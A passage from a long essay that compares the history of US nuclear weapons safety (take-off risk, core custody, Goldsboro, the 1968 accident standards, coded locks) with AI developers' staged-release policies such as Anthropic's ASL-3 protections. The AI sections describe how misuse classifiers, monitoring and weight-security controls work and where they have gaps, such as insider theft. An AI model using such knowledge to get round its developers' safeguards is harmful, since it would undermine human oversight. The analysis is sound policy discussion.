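| Who decided how much take-off risk to accept | Parsons and Farrell, against Groves's wishes | Groves, on his advisers' judgement |

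Fat Man took off with one fewer barrier than Little Boy, but its take-off was not necessarily more dangerous. The Weapons Committee had singled out the gun-type bomb for its danger in a fire, and Wellerstein also considers Little Boy the less safe design. A complete Fat Man was probably a smaller risk than a loaded Little Boy would have been. We cannot say how it compared with the unloaded Little Boy that took off, because nobody published figures for either.

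The people in charge also had fewer choices on 9 August. Before Hiroshima, Parsons and Farrell could make the base much safer by accepting a small loss of reliability. With Fat Man, they could only fly or wait, and they were under strong pressure to fly. Groves wanted the second attack to come before the Japanese could recover from the first. Forecasters expected five days of bad weather after the ninth, so he brought the mission forward by two days, although the scientific staff warned that this would add considerable uncertainty.

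Shortly before take-off, the flight engineer reported a faulty pump on a reserve tank holding at least 600 gallons of fuel. White Sands Missile Range Museum says that this would have grounded a bomber on an ordinary mission, and that Farrell "reluctantly accepted the risk". Air & Space Forces Magazine says that the pilot, Major Charles Sweeney, made the decision after Tibbets told him he could cancel. Both accounts may be right, since Sweeney could have chosen to go and Farrell agreed. The fault made an emergency landing with the bomb aboard more likely. Bockscar reached Okinawa with seven gallons of fuel left, even after dropping a bomb that weighed about five tons.

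Ramsey thought people might reasonably take such a chance once, but not routinely. Suppose each take-off has a one-in-1,000 chance of a nuclear accident. The chance of at least one accident in *n* take-offs is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 10 per cent for 100 take-offs and 63 per cent for 1,000. A country with two bombs might accept a one-in-1,000 risk on each take-off, but one that planned to keep hundreds ready needed a safer design.

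### Keeping the core apart

Ramsey told Oppenheimer that safety at take-off was worth some loss of efficiency and reliability, and suggested that crews could add the nuclear material in flight. Wellerstein writes that the next generation of American bombs worked this way. The core, which contained the nuclear material, stayed out of the bomb until the aircraft was clear of its base. A crash before then could still set off the bomb's ordinary explosives, but it could not cause a nuclear explosion. Designers had changed the bomb to restore the in-flight arming step that Fat Man lacked.

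Storing cores separately also provided a kind of lock. Anyone who stole a bomb without its core, or decided to use one without orders, would not have a working nuclear weapon. For several years, a civilian agency, rather than the military, held the cores. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the Atomic Energy Commission custody of all American atomic weapons, and only the President could order it to hand them over.

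This arrangement was slow, but at first there were few weapons. According to the *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), President Truman learned in April 1947 that the country had only about 13 atomic weapons. None was assembled, and no competent team was available to assemble them.

The armed forces wanted custody of the bombs almost from the start. They argued that a commander needed control of his weapons as well as his troops, that divided control could cause confusion in an emergency, and that the people who would use the bombs had to practise handling them. The Commission and its supporters replied that the weapons were too complicated for soldiers to maintain, and that its scientists needed access to them to find faults and improve the designs. Many people also believed on principle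 that civilians should control such powerful weapons.

In July 1948, a month after the Soviet blockade of Berlin began, Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked Truman to transfer the stockpile. Truman refused, citing public policy, the link between custody and research, the efficiency of the existing system and the state of the world.

Civilian custody was already limited in practice. By 1950, one storage site had eleven Commission employees and about 500 military personnel, and the military did much of the inspection and maintenance. The argument that soldiers could not look after the weapons had therefore lost most of its force, and the remaining argument for civilian custody was one of principle.

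### How readiness closed the gap

Over the next decade, the distance between the bombs and their cores shrank. In 1950, after the Korean War began, Truman let the military store bombs without cores in Britain, on Guam and aboard aircraft carriers. The cores stayed across the ocean in the United States, and the plan was to fly them out in a crisis. Storing the bombs abroad saved time and scarce transport aircraft.

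In 1951, Truman approved the first transfer of cores to the military, and the Air Force took them to Guam. Two years later, President Eisenhower allowed the armed forces to match cores with bombs on ships and at overseas bases where the United States alone could decide to deploy them. By the mid-1950s, the military was also spreading complete sets of bombs and cores among bases at home. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, expected to use most of their weapons in the first few days of a war, so they wanted the cores close to the aircraft. They also thought scattering the stockpile would make it harder for an enemy to destroy.

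Eisenhower kept one large exception. From 1955, the Commission retained custody of weapons with a yield above 600 kilotons, even on military bases. Under the original rules, nobody could put the core into one of these weapons unless a civilian custodian approved and was present. The rule could serve as both a lock against unauthorised acts and an interlock against careless ones.

The military soon complained that the rule caused too much delay. Ground crews that loaded one of these weapons without its core had to unload it to add the core. An aircraft that fled an attack on its base with an incomplete weapon would have to land somewhere before it could strike. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson raised these problems with the Commission in April 1956 and argued that dual custody served no real purpose.

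A practice alert in June 1955 exposed serious delays in authorising the transfer of weapons and notifying the people involved. In 1956, Eisenhower allowed weapons to be handed over in certain emergencies without a fresh decision from him. Military officers also began to replace the civilian custodians, first on ships and in transport and then at the bases. These officers held the weapons on the Commission's behalf, so custody was still formally separate from the armed forces, even though military officers now filled both roles. In February 1959, Eisenhower transferred custody of all the dispersed weapons to the Department of Defense.

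Wilson had a reasonable case, because a weapon that cannot be ready before its base is destroyed fails the "always" half of the rule. But commanders saw in every exercise how much time the extra stage took, while no report could record the accidents and unauthorised acts it prevented. This makes such a stage easy to remove gradually, with a good reason for each step.

Sealed weapons, which have the core permanently inside, removed the gap. The plan that Eisenhower approved in January 1959 assigned some of them to air defence and anti-submarine warfare, where crews might have had only minutes to respond. Missiles also made sealed weapons hard to avoid because, as Wellerstein points out, nobody could climb to the top of an intercontinental missile to put in its core. The old procedure, like Parsons's, had depended on a crew being near the weapon during the flight.

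Some manual barriers remained in use. In January 1969, National Guard units still manned more than half of the active air-defence units in the continental United States. They could not legally have custody of the nuclear warheads on their Nike Hercules missiles because they did not work for the Department of Defense, so a separate federal detachment at each site controlled access to the warhead's arming plug. But no crew could take the core out of a sealed bomb in a burning aircraft, so protection against that accident had to come from devices built into the weapon.

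## Weapons safety after the accidents: numerical standards and coded locks

Senior American officers trusted the devices inside sealed weapons before a serious accident had tested them. In 1958, the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion a "negligible factor", and a briefing officer told President Eisenhower that its probability "approaches zero". The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) quotes both statements from declassified documents.

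Engineers at Sandia were less confident. In a 1959 study they described nuclear safety as a matter of "playing percentages", because nobody could make a weapon both useful and absolutely safe. Weaver describes two early attempts to work out the percentages. The first, by the Department of Defense, assumed that the public would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major earthquakes. It recommended limiting the yearly risk to one in 100,000 for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 for the less powerful atomic bombs. A yearly risk of one in 125 adds up to nearly 8 per cent over ten years.

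The second study estimated the risk of an accidental explosion. It put the chance at one in 10 million over the lifetime of a weapon in storage. For weapons loaded onto aircraft, it put the chance each decade at one in five for a hydrogen bomb and 100 percent for an atomic bomb. These were rough guesses, but they implied that the danger came mostly from flying the weapons. The Air Force was then preparing to keep some of its bombers in the air at all hours with hydrogen bombs aboard.

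### Goldsboro, January 1961

Shortly after midnight on 24 January 1961, a B-52 on one of these airborne alert flights was trying to return to its base near Goldsboro, North Carolina, with a bad fuel leak in its right wing. The pilots lost control during the descent, and the commander ordered the crew to bail out at about 9,000 feet. Five of the eight men survived. The aircraft broke up, and its two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs fell out. Each was about 260 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina*.

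The first bomb's parachute opened, and it landed almost undamaged. The accident defeated three of its four safety mechanisms. One was a set of pins that the crew had to pull out from the cockpit before an attack. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes a 1987 review by the Sandia engineer R. N. Brodie, who found that the aircraft had twisted so violently as it broke up that it pulled a pin out. The bomb then went through the same stages as in a deliberate attack, and a firing signal followed when it hit the ground. A switch that the crew controlled was still set to "safe", and this prevented an explosion.

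Like the automatic devices in Little Boy, the mechanisms that operated during the fall were triggered by the drop itself, whether it was accidental or intended. Only the pins and the switch depended on a decision by the crew. After the breakup removed the pins, only the switch kept the bomb safe, as the green plugs had done for Little Boy on the way to Hiroshima.

The second bomb's parachute failed, so the bomb hit the ground at high speed before the arming sequence could finish. When investigators dug out its safety switch, the indicator pointed to "armed". Sandia's engineers concluded that the impact had turned the indicator and broken contacts that the bomb needed to explode. The impact had removed a barrier to detonation but, by luck, had also disabled the weapon. Designers later tried to ensure that accidents would disable weapons by design.

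Accounts of the second bomb conflict. The National Security Archive at first took the "armed" reading to mean that this bomb had come closest to exploding, but corrected itself after hearing from Eric Schlosser, the journalist who wrote *Command and Control* (2013), a history of nuclear weapons accidents. Brodie wrote that the bomb's ordinary explosives went off when it landed. Weaver says there was no explosion, and Wolfgang (*The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, 2012) says the same of both bombs. The bomb left a deep crater, which may explain the confusion. Searchers never found one large component, which contained highly enriched uranium, and the government bought the right to prevent digging there.

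### How close it came

In an internal Sandia film that Wellerstein transcribes, an engineer says that some people could claim the bomb had "worked exactly like designed", while others could say that every switch but one had operated. Both descriptions are accurate, and the disagreement is over how reassuring it is that one switch did not operate.

Parker Jones, a Sandia supervisor, reviewed the accident in 1969 and wrote that only "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a major catastrophe. He also pointed out that aircraft had flown with the same kind of switch wrongly enabled because of faulty wiring or human error. According to the Sandia film, there were more than thirty such incidents.

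Defense Secretary Robert McNamara shared Jones's alarm. At a meeting in January 1963, he said that the United States had avoided nuclear explosions in North Carolina and Texas "by the slightest margin of chance". He had a reason to stress the danger, because he was arguing against giving commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons, but Sandia's engineers described Goldsboro in similar terms.

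Jones has the better argument. In this accident, only one of the first bomb's four safety mechanisms, the switch, was left to prevent an explosion, so the bomb's chance of exploding was the chance that the switch was in the wrong position. That chance is unknown, because nobody has published the number of flights over which the thirty-odd incidents occurred. But even if crews flew with a wrongly set switch only once in 1,000 flights, a bomb in this accident would have been 1,000 times as likely to explode as the 1968 standards allowed.

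The Air Force had also been slow to deal with a known weakness. General Thomas Power, who commanded its bombers, complained in February 1959 about the cords that crews used to pull out the pins, though partly out of concern for how quickly the bombers could react. A programme to remove the cords was under way by the time of the crash, but nobody had yet modified the two Goldsboro bombs. In their February 1961 report, Sandia's engineers urged the Air Force to hurry.

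### Palomares and Thule

The flights continued for another seven years. In January 1966, a B-52 collided with a refuelling tanker over the Spanish village of Palomares. The ordinary explosives in two of its four hydrogen bombs went off on the ground and scattered plutonium. A third bomb lay in the Mediterranean until April. American crews shipped about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation to the United States. Earlier accidents had contaminated only military property, according to Wolfgang, so Palomares made nuclear weapons safety a public and diplomatic problem.

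In January 1968, another B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule, an American base in Greenland, and fire destroyed all four of its bombs. The United States cancelled its airborne alert the next day. Arms Control Wonk (2013) points out that this was seven years after Goldsboro. The near miss at Goldsboro, which the public knew little about, had led to better switches, but the United States didn't end the flights until accidents had contaminated two sites in allied territory. By the time Jones wrote in 1969 that the Mark 39 had not been safe enough for airborne alert, the alert had already ended.

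### The standards of 1968

Ending the flights made accidents less frequent without making any weapon safer. On 14 March 1968, less than two months after Thule, Carl Walske, the assistant to the Secretary of Defense for atomic energy, set limits on the chance that a weapon could explode by accident:

- In normal storage and use, the chance must not exceed one in a billion over the lifetime of each weapon.
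- In an accident, the chance must not exceed one in a million each time a weapon is exposed to one.

Walske's letter defines normal conditions as those in which the military expects the weapon to remain fully reliable, and abnormal conditions, such as a fire or a crash, as those in which it does not. Wolfgang adds that an explosion counts as nuclear for this purpose if the nuclear yield exceeds the equivalent of four pounds of TNT. A separate rule requires the chance of a nuclear explosion to be below one in a million if an accident, such as a crash or a bullet strike, sets off the weapon's ordinary explosives at a single point.

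Agencies had already been using figures like these, but they had not agreed on what the figures meant. In a stockpile of about 30,000 nuclear weapons, a risk of one in a million per weapon per year would mean about a 3 per cent chance each year of an accidental explosion somewhere in the stockpile. The same figure for the whole stockpile over its whole life would mean a negligible danger. Walske settled the matter by stating his limits per weapon.

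He also ruled out meeting them by relying on crashes being rare. Some agencies had multiplied the chance that a weapon would explode in a crash by the chance of a crash, so a dangerous bomb could pass if its aircraft seldom crashed. The 1968 standard requires designers to assume that the accident has already happened, so a low crash rate cannot make up for an unsafe weapon.

The limits apply only until the weapon receives its pre-arm signal. On the Hiroshima flight, that period would roughly be the hours before Jeppson put in the red plugs. The limits also cover only malfunctions and accidents, so a weapon could meet both and still be easy for a rogue officer to use.

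Proving that a weapon meets the limits is difficult. If engineers test *n* copies of a part and none fails, they can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below one in a million, they would need roughly three million tests without a failure, and most weapon types exist in far smaller numbers. Even a limit of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests. According to Wolfgang, this is why designers combine several barriers with modest failure rates instead of trying to build a nearly perfect one.

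### How barriers combine

Suppose a weapon has three barriers, each of which fails once in 1,000 accidents. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same accident is 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a billion. This is 1,000 times lower than Walske's limit for accidents.

Now suppose that one accident in 10,000 is severe enough to defeat every barrier at once. If *c* is the chance of this shared cause, *p* is the chance that a barrier fails for its own reasons, and *n* is the number of barriers, the chance that they all fail is:

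*c* + (1 − *c*)*pⁿ*

With *c* at one in 10,000 and *p* at one in 1,000, the results are:

| Barriers | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 900 |
| 2 | 1 in a million | About 1 in 9,900 |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in a trillion | About 1 in 10,000 |

With three barriers, the shared cause makes failure about 100,000 times more likely, which puts the risk at 100 times Walske's limit. A fourth barrier of the same kind would barely reduce that risk, but halving the chance of the shared cause would halve it. To meet the one-in-a-million limit with three barriers, designers would have to show that such a cause arises in fewer than about one accident in a million.

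At Goldsboro, the breakup and the fall were a shared cause that defeated three of the four safety mechanisms. Multiplying the four failure rates together would have given a reassuringly small number, but it would have been wrong because the failures were not independent. Weaver warns that independence becomes harder to achieve as a design grows more complex. Most of the work in such a calculation is showing that the failures are independent, so that their rates can be multiplied.

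### Strong links and weak links

Two accidents three days apart in December 1964 showed why designers could not prepare only for a list of likely events. On 5 December, work on a fuse in a Minuteman missile silo in South Dakota accidentally fired a small rocket, which knocked the warhead off the missile and sent it falling about 75 feet to the silo floor. According to the National Security Archive (2022), Sandia's investigators were as worried about the recovery as about the fall, because careless handling could have made the damaged weapon more dangerous. They recommended that the weapons laboratories send experts after any future accident, whether or not the Air Force asked for them.

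On 8 December, a bomber carrying five nuclear weapons had an accident while taxiing on an icy airfield in Indiana and caught fire. The weapons went from extreme cold to intense heat, a combination their designers had not anticipated.

In 1968, Sandia set up a group to study how weapons behaved in accidents. It tested the parts that were supposed to keep electricity away from the critical components, and found that fire and crushing could make them behave unpredictably. Weaver writes that the results shocked even the safety engineers. Within about two years they had developed a new approach, Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, based on three principles:

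- Isolation keeps stray energy away from the parts that could start a nuclear explosion.
- Incompatibility means that the signal for authorised use must be unlike anything that an accident or ordinary equipment would produce.
- Inoperability means that in a severe accident, the weapon must become permanently unable to work before its barriers give way.

A strong link is a barrier that designers expect to survive severe conditions and keep the weapon safe. A weak link is a part the weapon needs to explode, designed to fail early and harmlessly. No barrier can survive every fire, so the design relies on the weak link failing first. Wolfgang compares the weak link to the small tube in a fire sprinkler, which has to break long before the heat damages the rest of the sprinkler head.

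Engineers therefore need to show that the parts will fail in the right order, but they don't need to predict exactly how hot a fire will get or how long it will burn. At Goldsboro, the second bomb's switch had moved to "armed" and broken in the same impact, and nobody had planned the order. Weak links were meant to make parts fail dependably in a safe order.

The principles also partly address the problem of shared causes. A fire that threatens the strong link also destroys the weak link, so a cause common to both can leave the weapon safer. Designers still need several sets of protections that do not fail for the same reason, so independence is often listed as a fourth principle.

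### Why adoption took decades

Sandia had the new approach by about 1970, but almost every weapon in service in the 1970s needed some change to meet the new requirements. The Department of Defense and the laboratories were reluctant to pay for changing them all, so they mostly waited to include the protections in new weapons or in old ones due for modernisation. Weaver notes that around 1990 a panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell reported to the House Armed Services Committee that only half of the weapons in the stockpile had these protections.

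Some of the people responsible for the stockpile also resented the criticism. William Stevens, a Sandia engineer who worked on weapons safety for about thirty years, describes the disputes in a history that the National Security Archive obtained and published. Sandia proposed devices to guard against mistakes by weapon handlers in missile units, and its staff called them "goofproofers". Air Force officers replied that they had no personnel who goofed off.

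In 1974, Sandia vice president Glenn Fowler warned that seven types of air-delivered weapons had safety problems serious enough to require changes or retirement. Stevens says that the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission responded with "mostly delaying actions". Sandia's staff took a board of burnt and crushed weapon parts to their briefings, which angered some defence officials, who saw it as a challenge to how they managed the stockpile.

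Those who favored waiting argued that no weapon had ever exploded by accident. A formal review in the 1970s could not establish how likely a nuclear explosion was in certain accidents, or even how unsafe a given weapon was. According to Brodie's history, taking this uncertainty seriously could have meant replacing the whole stockpile. Senior officials decided instead to do more studies and improve safety gradually as better weapons arrived.

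Wolfgang counts 32 American nuclear weapon accidents, none of which caused a nuclear explosion, but this record is weak evidence that the weapons were safe. If all 32 accidents had been equally dangerous, it would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a risk above about 9 per cent per accident. Walske's limit was one in a million. Many of the early accidents also involved weapons without their cores in place, which makes the evidence even weaker.

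Sandia's engineers then named four weapons that needed urgent attention, including the warhead for the Nike Hercules air-defence missile. The Department of Defense accepted their recommendations in principle in 1979. Changes followed, but Brodie still listed the same four weapons as a concern in his 1987 history.

Outside pressure ended one of the longest disputes. Sandia had doubts about the warhead of a short-range missile that B-52s carried on ground alert, and senior officials at the Pentagon and the Department of Energy had avoided questions about it. By 1990, Senator John Glenn had taken an interest, laboratory directors had testified to Congress, and *The Washington Post* had reported the problem. Defense Secretary Richard Cheney then permanently banned crews from loading the missile onto alert bombers in peacetime. Like the end of airborne alert in 1968, the ban didn't require redesigning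 anything.

Cost and reliability were real concerns, and some delay was reasonable when a replacement weapon was already on the way, but these reasons do not explain a delay of twenty years. In *Command and Control*, Schlosser describes safety improvements that engineers considered urgent but that waited years or even decades for military approval and money. The people asking for a change had to show that it was necessary, while opponents could point to another year without an explosion.

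The protections eventually spread. At a 2012 workshop of the American Association for the Advancement of Science and the Union of Concerned Scientists, participants were generally not very worried about the safety of existing warheads and were more concerned about command and control, cost and new threats to security.

### Locks for weapons abroad

Strong and weak links protect against accidents, whereas permissive action links arose from the worry that someone might use a working weapon without the President's permission. By the early 1960s, the United States had stored about 3,000 nuclear weapons in Europe, and few had locks, according to an article by Schlosser quoted in Isegoria's *The Truths Behind ‘Dr. Strangelove’*. Some were for use by allied forces, and there was little to stop Turkish, Dutch, Italian, British or German officers from firing them without American approval.

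In October 1961, Sandia's engineers recommended coded controls and a rule that nobody should have access to a weapon alone. President Kennedy doubted whether the existing arrangements for weapons assigned to allies were legal. He and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to NATO countries until there were plans for locks, according to the National Security Archive.

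On 29 May 1962, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, sent him a memo on what the locks might achieve. The memo is attached to the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). Wiesner listed four aims in order of technical difficulty:

1. Stop a single mentally disturbed person from using a weapon.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements for American control.
3. Prevent American or allied forces from using weapons without permission during a crisis or a battle.
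4. Make weapons useless to a group or a foreign power that seized them.

Wiesner thought that existing measures had partly achieved the first aim and that the fourth needed further research. He expected the available equipment to give "probably decisive" protection against a disturbed individual and to deter troops from using weapons without orders.

On 6 June 1962, Kennedy chose the broadest of five options. His directive, National Security Action Memorandum 160, called for locks on all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those held by American forces. Wiesner estimated that this would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964. Locking only the weapons held by non-American forces would have been cheaper, but it would have implied that only allies might use the weapons without authorisation. In March 1963, the government gave the work the highest national priority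 (US National Security Council, *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL*, 1963).

According to Schlosser's *Command and Control*, the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines had all opposed the coded locks. The Joint Chiefs argued that no single device could be expected to improve both safety and readiness, and they considered the weapons in Europe safe enough for the job they had to do. Partly to soften this opposition, supporters changed "prescribed" to "permissive" in the locks' name because it sounded less restrictive.

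Wiesner answered that the locks were simple enough not to make the weapons themselves less reliable. The greater risk was that the code might not reach a unit in time, but he argued that any system able to deliver an order to fire should also be able to deliver a code. This is fair as long as communications survive, but after an enemy attack a unit might have a working weapon, a good reason to use it and nobody left to send the code. The Joint Chiefs were right that the locks had a drawback, although it was the dependence on communications more than any effect on the weapon.

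The Navy made a similar argument about submarines, which may be out of contact for long periods. On ships, it had long relied on a removable component that the local commander kept until the decision to fire. Stevens writes that the Navy found this arrangement "intolerable" for submarine missiles because it would make them less ready. Yet a later safety review found that a knowledgeable crew member could have launched a Polaris submarine missile without permission. The Navy proposed a remedy, but civilian officials judged it inadequate and required changes costing millions of dollars.

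### The dispute over the Minuteman codes

Kennedy's directive did not cover the Minuteman missiles based in the United States. In August 1963, officials put off a decision on locks for them until they had seen a feasibility study, according to the US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963).

Minuteman missiles later received launch codes. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a critic of American nuclear policy, reported that the Strategic Air Command had set the codes to zeros so that the lock could not delay a launch. The Air Force denies this. Schlosser wrote in *The New Yorker*, as quoted in Candler Blog's *The Truths Behind ‘Dr. Strangelove’* (2014), that more than one source had told him the launch code was the same at every Minuteman site. The Air Force also denied that claim.

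Schlosser's sources support part of Blair's account, but a code could be the same everywhere without being all zeros. The exact digits matter less than who knew them. A code known to the launch crews could not stop them from launching without permission, however complicated it was, but even a code used everywhere would have restrained them if only higher command knew it. The dispute remains open because the public evidence is mainly personal accounts on one side and an official denial on the other.

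Blair's claim is plausible partly because Wiesner had described a lawful version of the same thing. He assured Kennedy that, if necessary, commanders could give the code to the American custodian with each unit. The weapons would then be as ready, and as loosely controlled, as they had been without locks. An organisation that values readiness above control can therefore give up most of a lock's benefit without damaging or removing it.

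### No recall after launch

The safety measures described so far all act before an attack is under way. After that, the options depend on whether people are still aboard the vehicle carrying the weapon. Commanders can call a bomber back by radio, as they could have recalled the Enola Gay. The Strategic Air Command went further and required bombers that took off on warning to turn back at a set point unless they received a valid order to continue. This was fail-safe because a bomber with a broken radio would return home.

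Nobody can recall an American nuclear missile after launch or disarm it in flight. This is partly a choice, since safety officers can destroy a missile that goes off course during a test. Missiles kept ready for war have no such system because an enemy who learned the command could use it to defeat an attack, and a fault could destroy a missile that the President wanted to arrive. After launch, when a mistake would be hardest to correct, the design favors the "always" half of the always/never rule.

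This makes the decision to launch much more dangerous. The National Security Archive (2019) describes a long argument over whether the United States should fire its missiles on warning of an attack, before enemy warheads could destroy them. Richard Garwin, a physicist who advised the government, thought the option could strengthen deterrence. Fred Iklé, later a senior defence official under President Reagan, condemned it. A missile launched on a false warning could not be recalled, unlike a bomber that might still be hours from its target. Minuteman missiles nevertheless stayed on high alert after the Cold War ended.

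When engineers worried about unwanted launches, they usually added another barrier on the ground. In the 1980s, the Army planned launch exercises for its Pershing II missile in which the countdown stopped one second before take-off. Stevens feared that someone could turn an exercise into a real launch, and formally dissented. An Army captain, John Wagner, found a solution that required a coded signal before the missile could fly. The code made an unauthorised launch less likely, but it could not stop a missile after launch.

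In March 2022, India accidentally fired a supersonic missile into Pakistan. It carried no nuclear warhead, and the two countries avoided a wider conflict, but nobody stopped it before it crossed the border. Nuclear weapons offer interlocks and locks refined over decades as a model for an AI kill switch, but no ready design for stopping a weapon already in motion.

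## Staged release of AI models: capability thresholds and widening access

Walske's 1968 standards set a limit for weapon designers on the chance of an accidental explosion. AI developers have no comparable figure, but several now publish conditions that their models must meet before release. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such conditions in September 2023, in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy named capabilities that could make a model catastrophically dangerous and set out the protections each one required. Other leading companies followed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, such frameworks later became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

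### Claude Opus 4 and the first use of ASL-3

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections than it had given any earlier model, which it described as "activating" AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic was putting barriers around a capability that might already exist, which is nearly the opposite of what Parsons and Jeppson did when they armed Little Boy by removing the barriers to its use.

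That capability was helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model reaches the CBRN-3 threshold when it could greatly help people with only basic technical training, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to acquire, make or use these weapons.

The navigator of the Enola Gay could see when the aircraft had passed Saipan, but Anthropic's staff and outside testers had to infer whether a model had passed the CBRN-3 threshold from its performance on substitute tasks. The company found that the closer a model came to the threshold, the longer it took to decide whether the model had passed it.

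Anthropic therefore decided to protect its next most advanced model whether or not tests had shown that this was necessary. It made the decision after launching its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had stayed well below the threshold but had improved on tasks related to biological weapons. The company wanted the protections ready before it needed them, and it expected the first version to have faults that only practice would reveal.

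Opus 4 then did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the substitute tasks, and some outside testers reported that it behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had examined. Anthropic still could not confirm that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released with it, had improved less, so it kept the baseline ASL-2 protections.

The policy allowed for this uncertainty. When Anthropic announced the decision, it explained that it had to apply the higher standard if a model reached the threshold or if the company had not yet established that the model was far enough below it. The Air Force similarly does not count a probably harmless bomb as safe until someone can prove its condition. In the 1970s, the Pentagon instead left Sandia's engineers to prove that its older weapons were dangerous.

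Anthropic's choice also resembles Birch's argument for loading Little Boy in flight. Unnecessary protections would have wasted some computing power and annoyed some customers. If the company had left the protections out and the model had crossed the threshold, the harm could have been enormous. The company could see which mistake was worse without knowing the exact probabilities.

Under the policy then in force, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decided which level a model needed, and no outside body had to agree.

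Anthropic kept the option of returning Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further tests showed that it didn't need ASL-3. The company later released Opus 4.1 under ASL-3 on the same precautionary grounds, according to its *Claude 4.1 System Card*. By June 2026, it was using the ASL-3 filters for chemical and biological misuse on all its recent frontier models.

### What the protections do

Anthropic's advisers on biological security thought a beginner would need a model's help repeatedly over a long period. The filters are therefore designed to stop sustained assistance, and only incidentally block single facts that anyone could look up. They are separate AI models, called classifiers, that check the user's requests and the main model's answers and block a narrow range of harmful information. At first they covered only biological weapons.

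Slower systems check the traffic afterwards for anything the classifiers missed. Anthropic also pays outside researchers to report ways around the filters, and it aims to close each gap within days or weeks. Customers whose legitimate work overlaps with the blocked subjects can apply for an exemption from some classifiers, and the company can cancel the exemption if it suspects misuse.

These safeguards work only while the model runs where Anthropic can monitor it. A thief who copied the weights could run the model elsewhere without any of the filters. Theft is a shared cause of failure, like the breakup of the bomber at Goldsboro, so adding another classifier would not protect against it. For this reason, half of the ASL-3 standard concerns security.

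Anthropic describes more than 100 security controls. Under one, an employee who needs access to model weights must give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Sandia's engineers recommended a similar two-person rule for nuclear weapons in 1961.

A less familiar control limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Copying the weights takes at least as long as their size divided by the maximum transfer rate. If they fill one terabyte, a thief would need about 17 minutes at one gigabyte per second, but nearly 12 days at one megabyte per second. A low enough limit gives someone time to notice the theft and stop it. In 2025, Anthropic called its version preliminary and said that it had not yet lowered the rates that far.

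The security standard does not cover some of the most capable thieves: states that target Anthropic specifically, and "sophisticated insiders", whom the company defines as people who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic excludes the outside groups because it expects the model to add little to the harm they could already do. That reason is weaker for insiders, because an employee who stole the weights could pass them on to someone whom the model would help a great deal.

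It is also unclear how well the protections have to work. The policy asked for measures "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says the company cannot quantify this requirement because no solid real-world statistics exist on AI-assisted weapons attacks. The company interprets it as a requirement to find the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in them. It acknowledges that others might read the words more strictly, but argues that the burdens of demanding perfect protection would outweigh the benefits.

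Walske had no statistics on accidental nuclear explosions either, because there had never been one. His limits set the risk the government would tolerate, and engineers then had to work out how to show that a weapon met them. The lack of data is therefore a better explanation for why Anthropic cannot prove that it meets a numerical limit than for why it has not set one. But AI developers do face an extra difficulty, because people who want to misuse a model will keep looking for a gap, whereas a fire does not search for the weakest part of a bomb. A failure rate measured this month may therefore be wrong by next month.

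### Thresholds now, at Anthropic and elsewhere

The first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic replaced this scheme with a substantially different one on 24 February 2026, and by 8 July the policy had reached version 3.4.

Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework. The new version separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. According to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, the company admitted that its capability thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, grades itself against them, and publishes periodic reports on its models' risks. Anthropic's *Responsible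 Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also provides for outside reviewers of these reports.

The original promise worked like an interlock on the company, which could not go ahead without the protections. The current policy relies more on disclosure, which lets readers of a risk report object to a release but not prevent it.

Anthropic still tests its models against thresholds. It currently has two for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, covers models that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The higher one, CB-2, covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

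OpenAI and Google use similar schemes. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company rewrote in April 2025, has two levels. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that it had reached that level, much as Anthropic had done two months earlier. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" and uses early-warning tests meant to raise an alert while a model is still some way below one. All three companies write their own thresholds, and their own managers decide what to do when a model approaches one.

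### Mythos and Fable: one model, two levels of access

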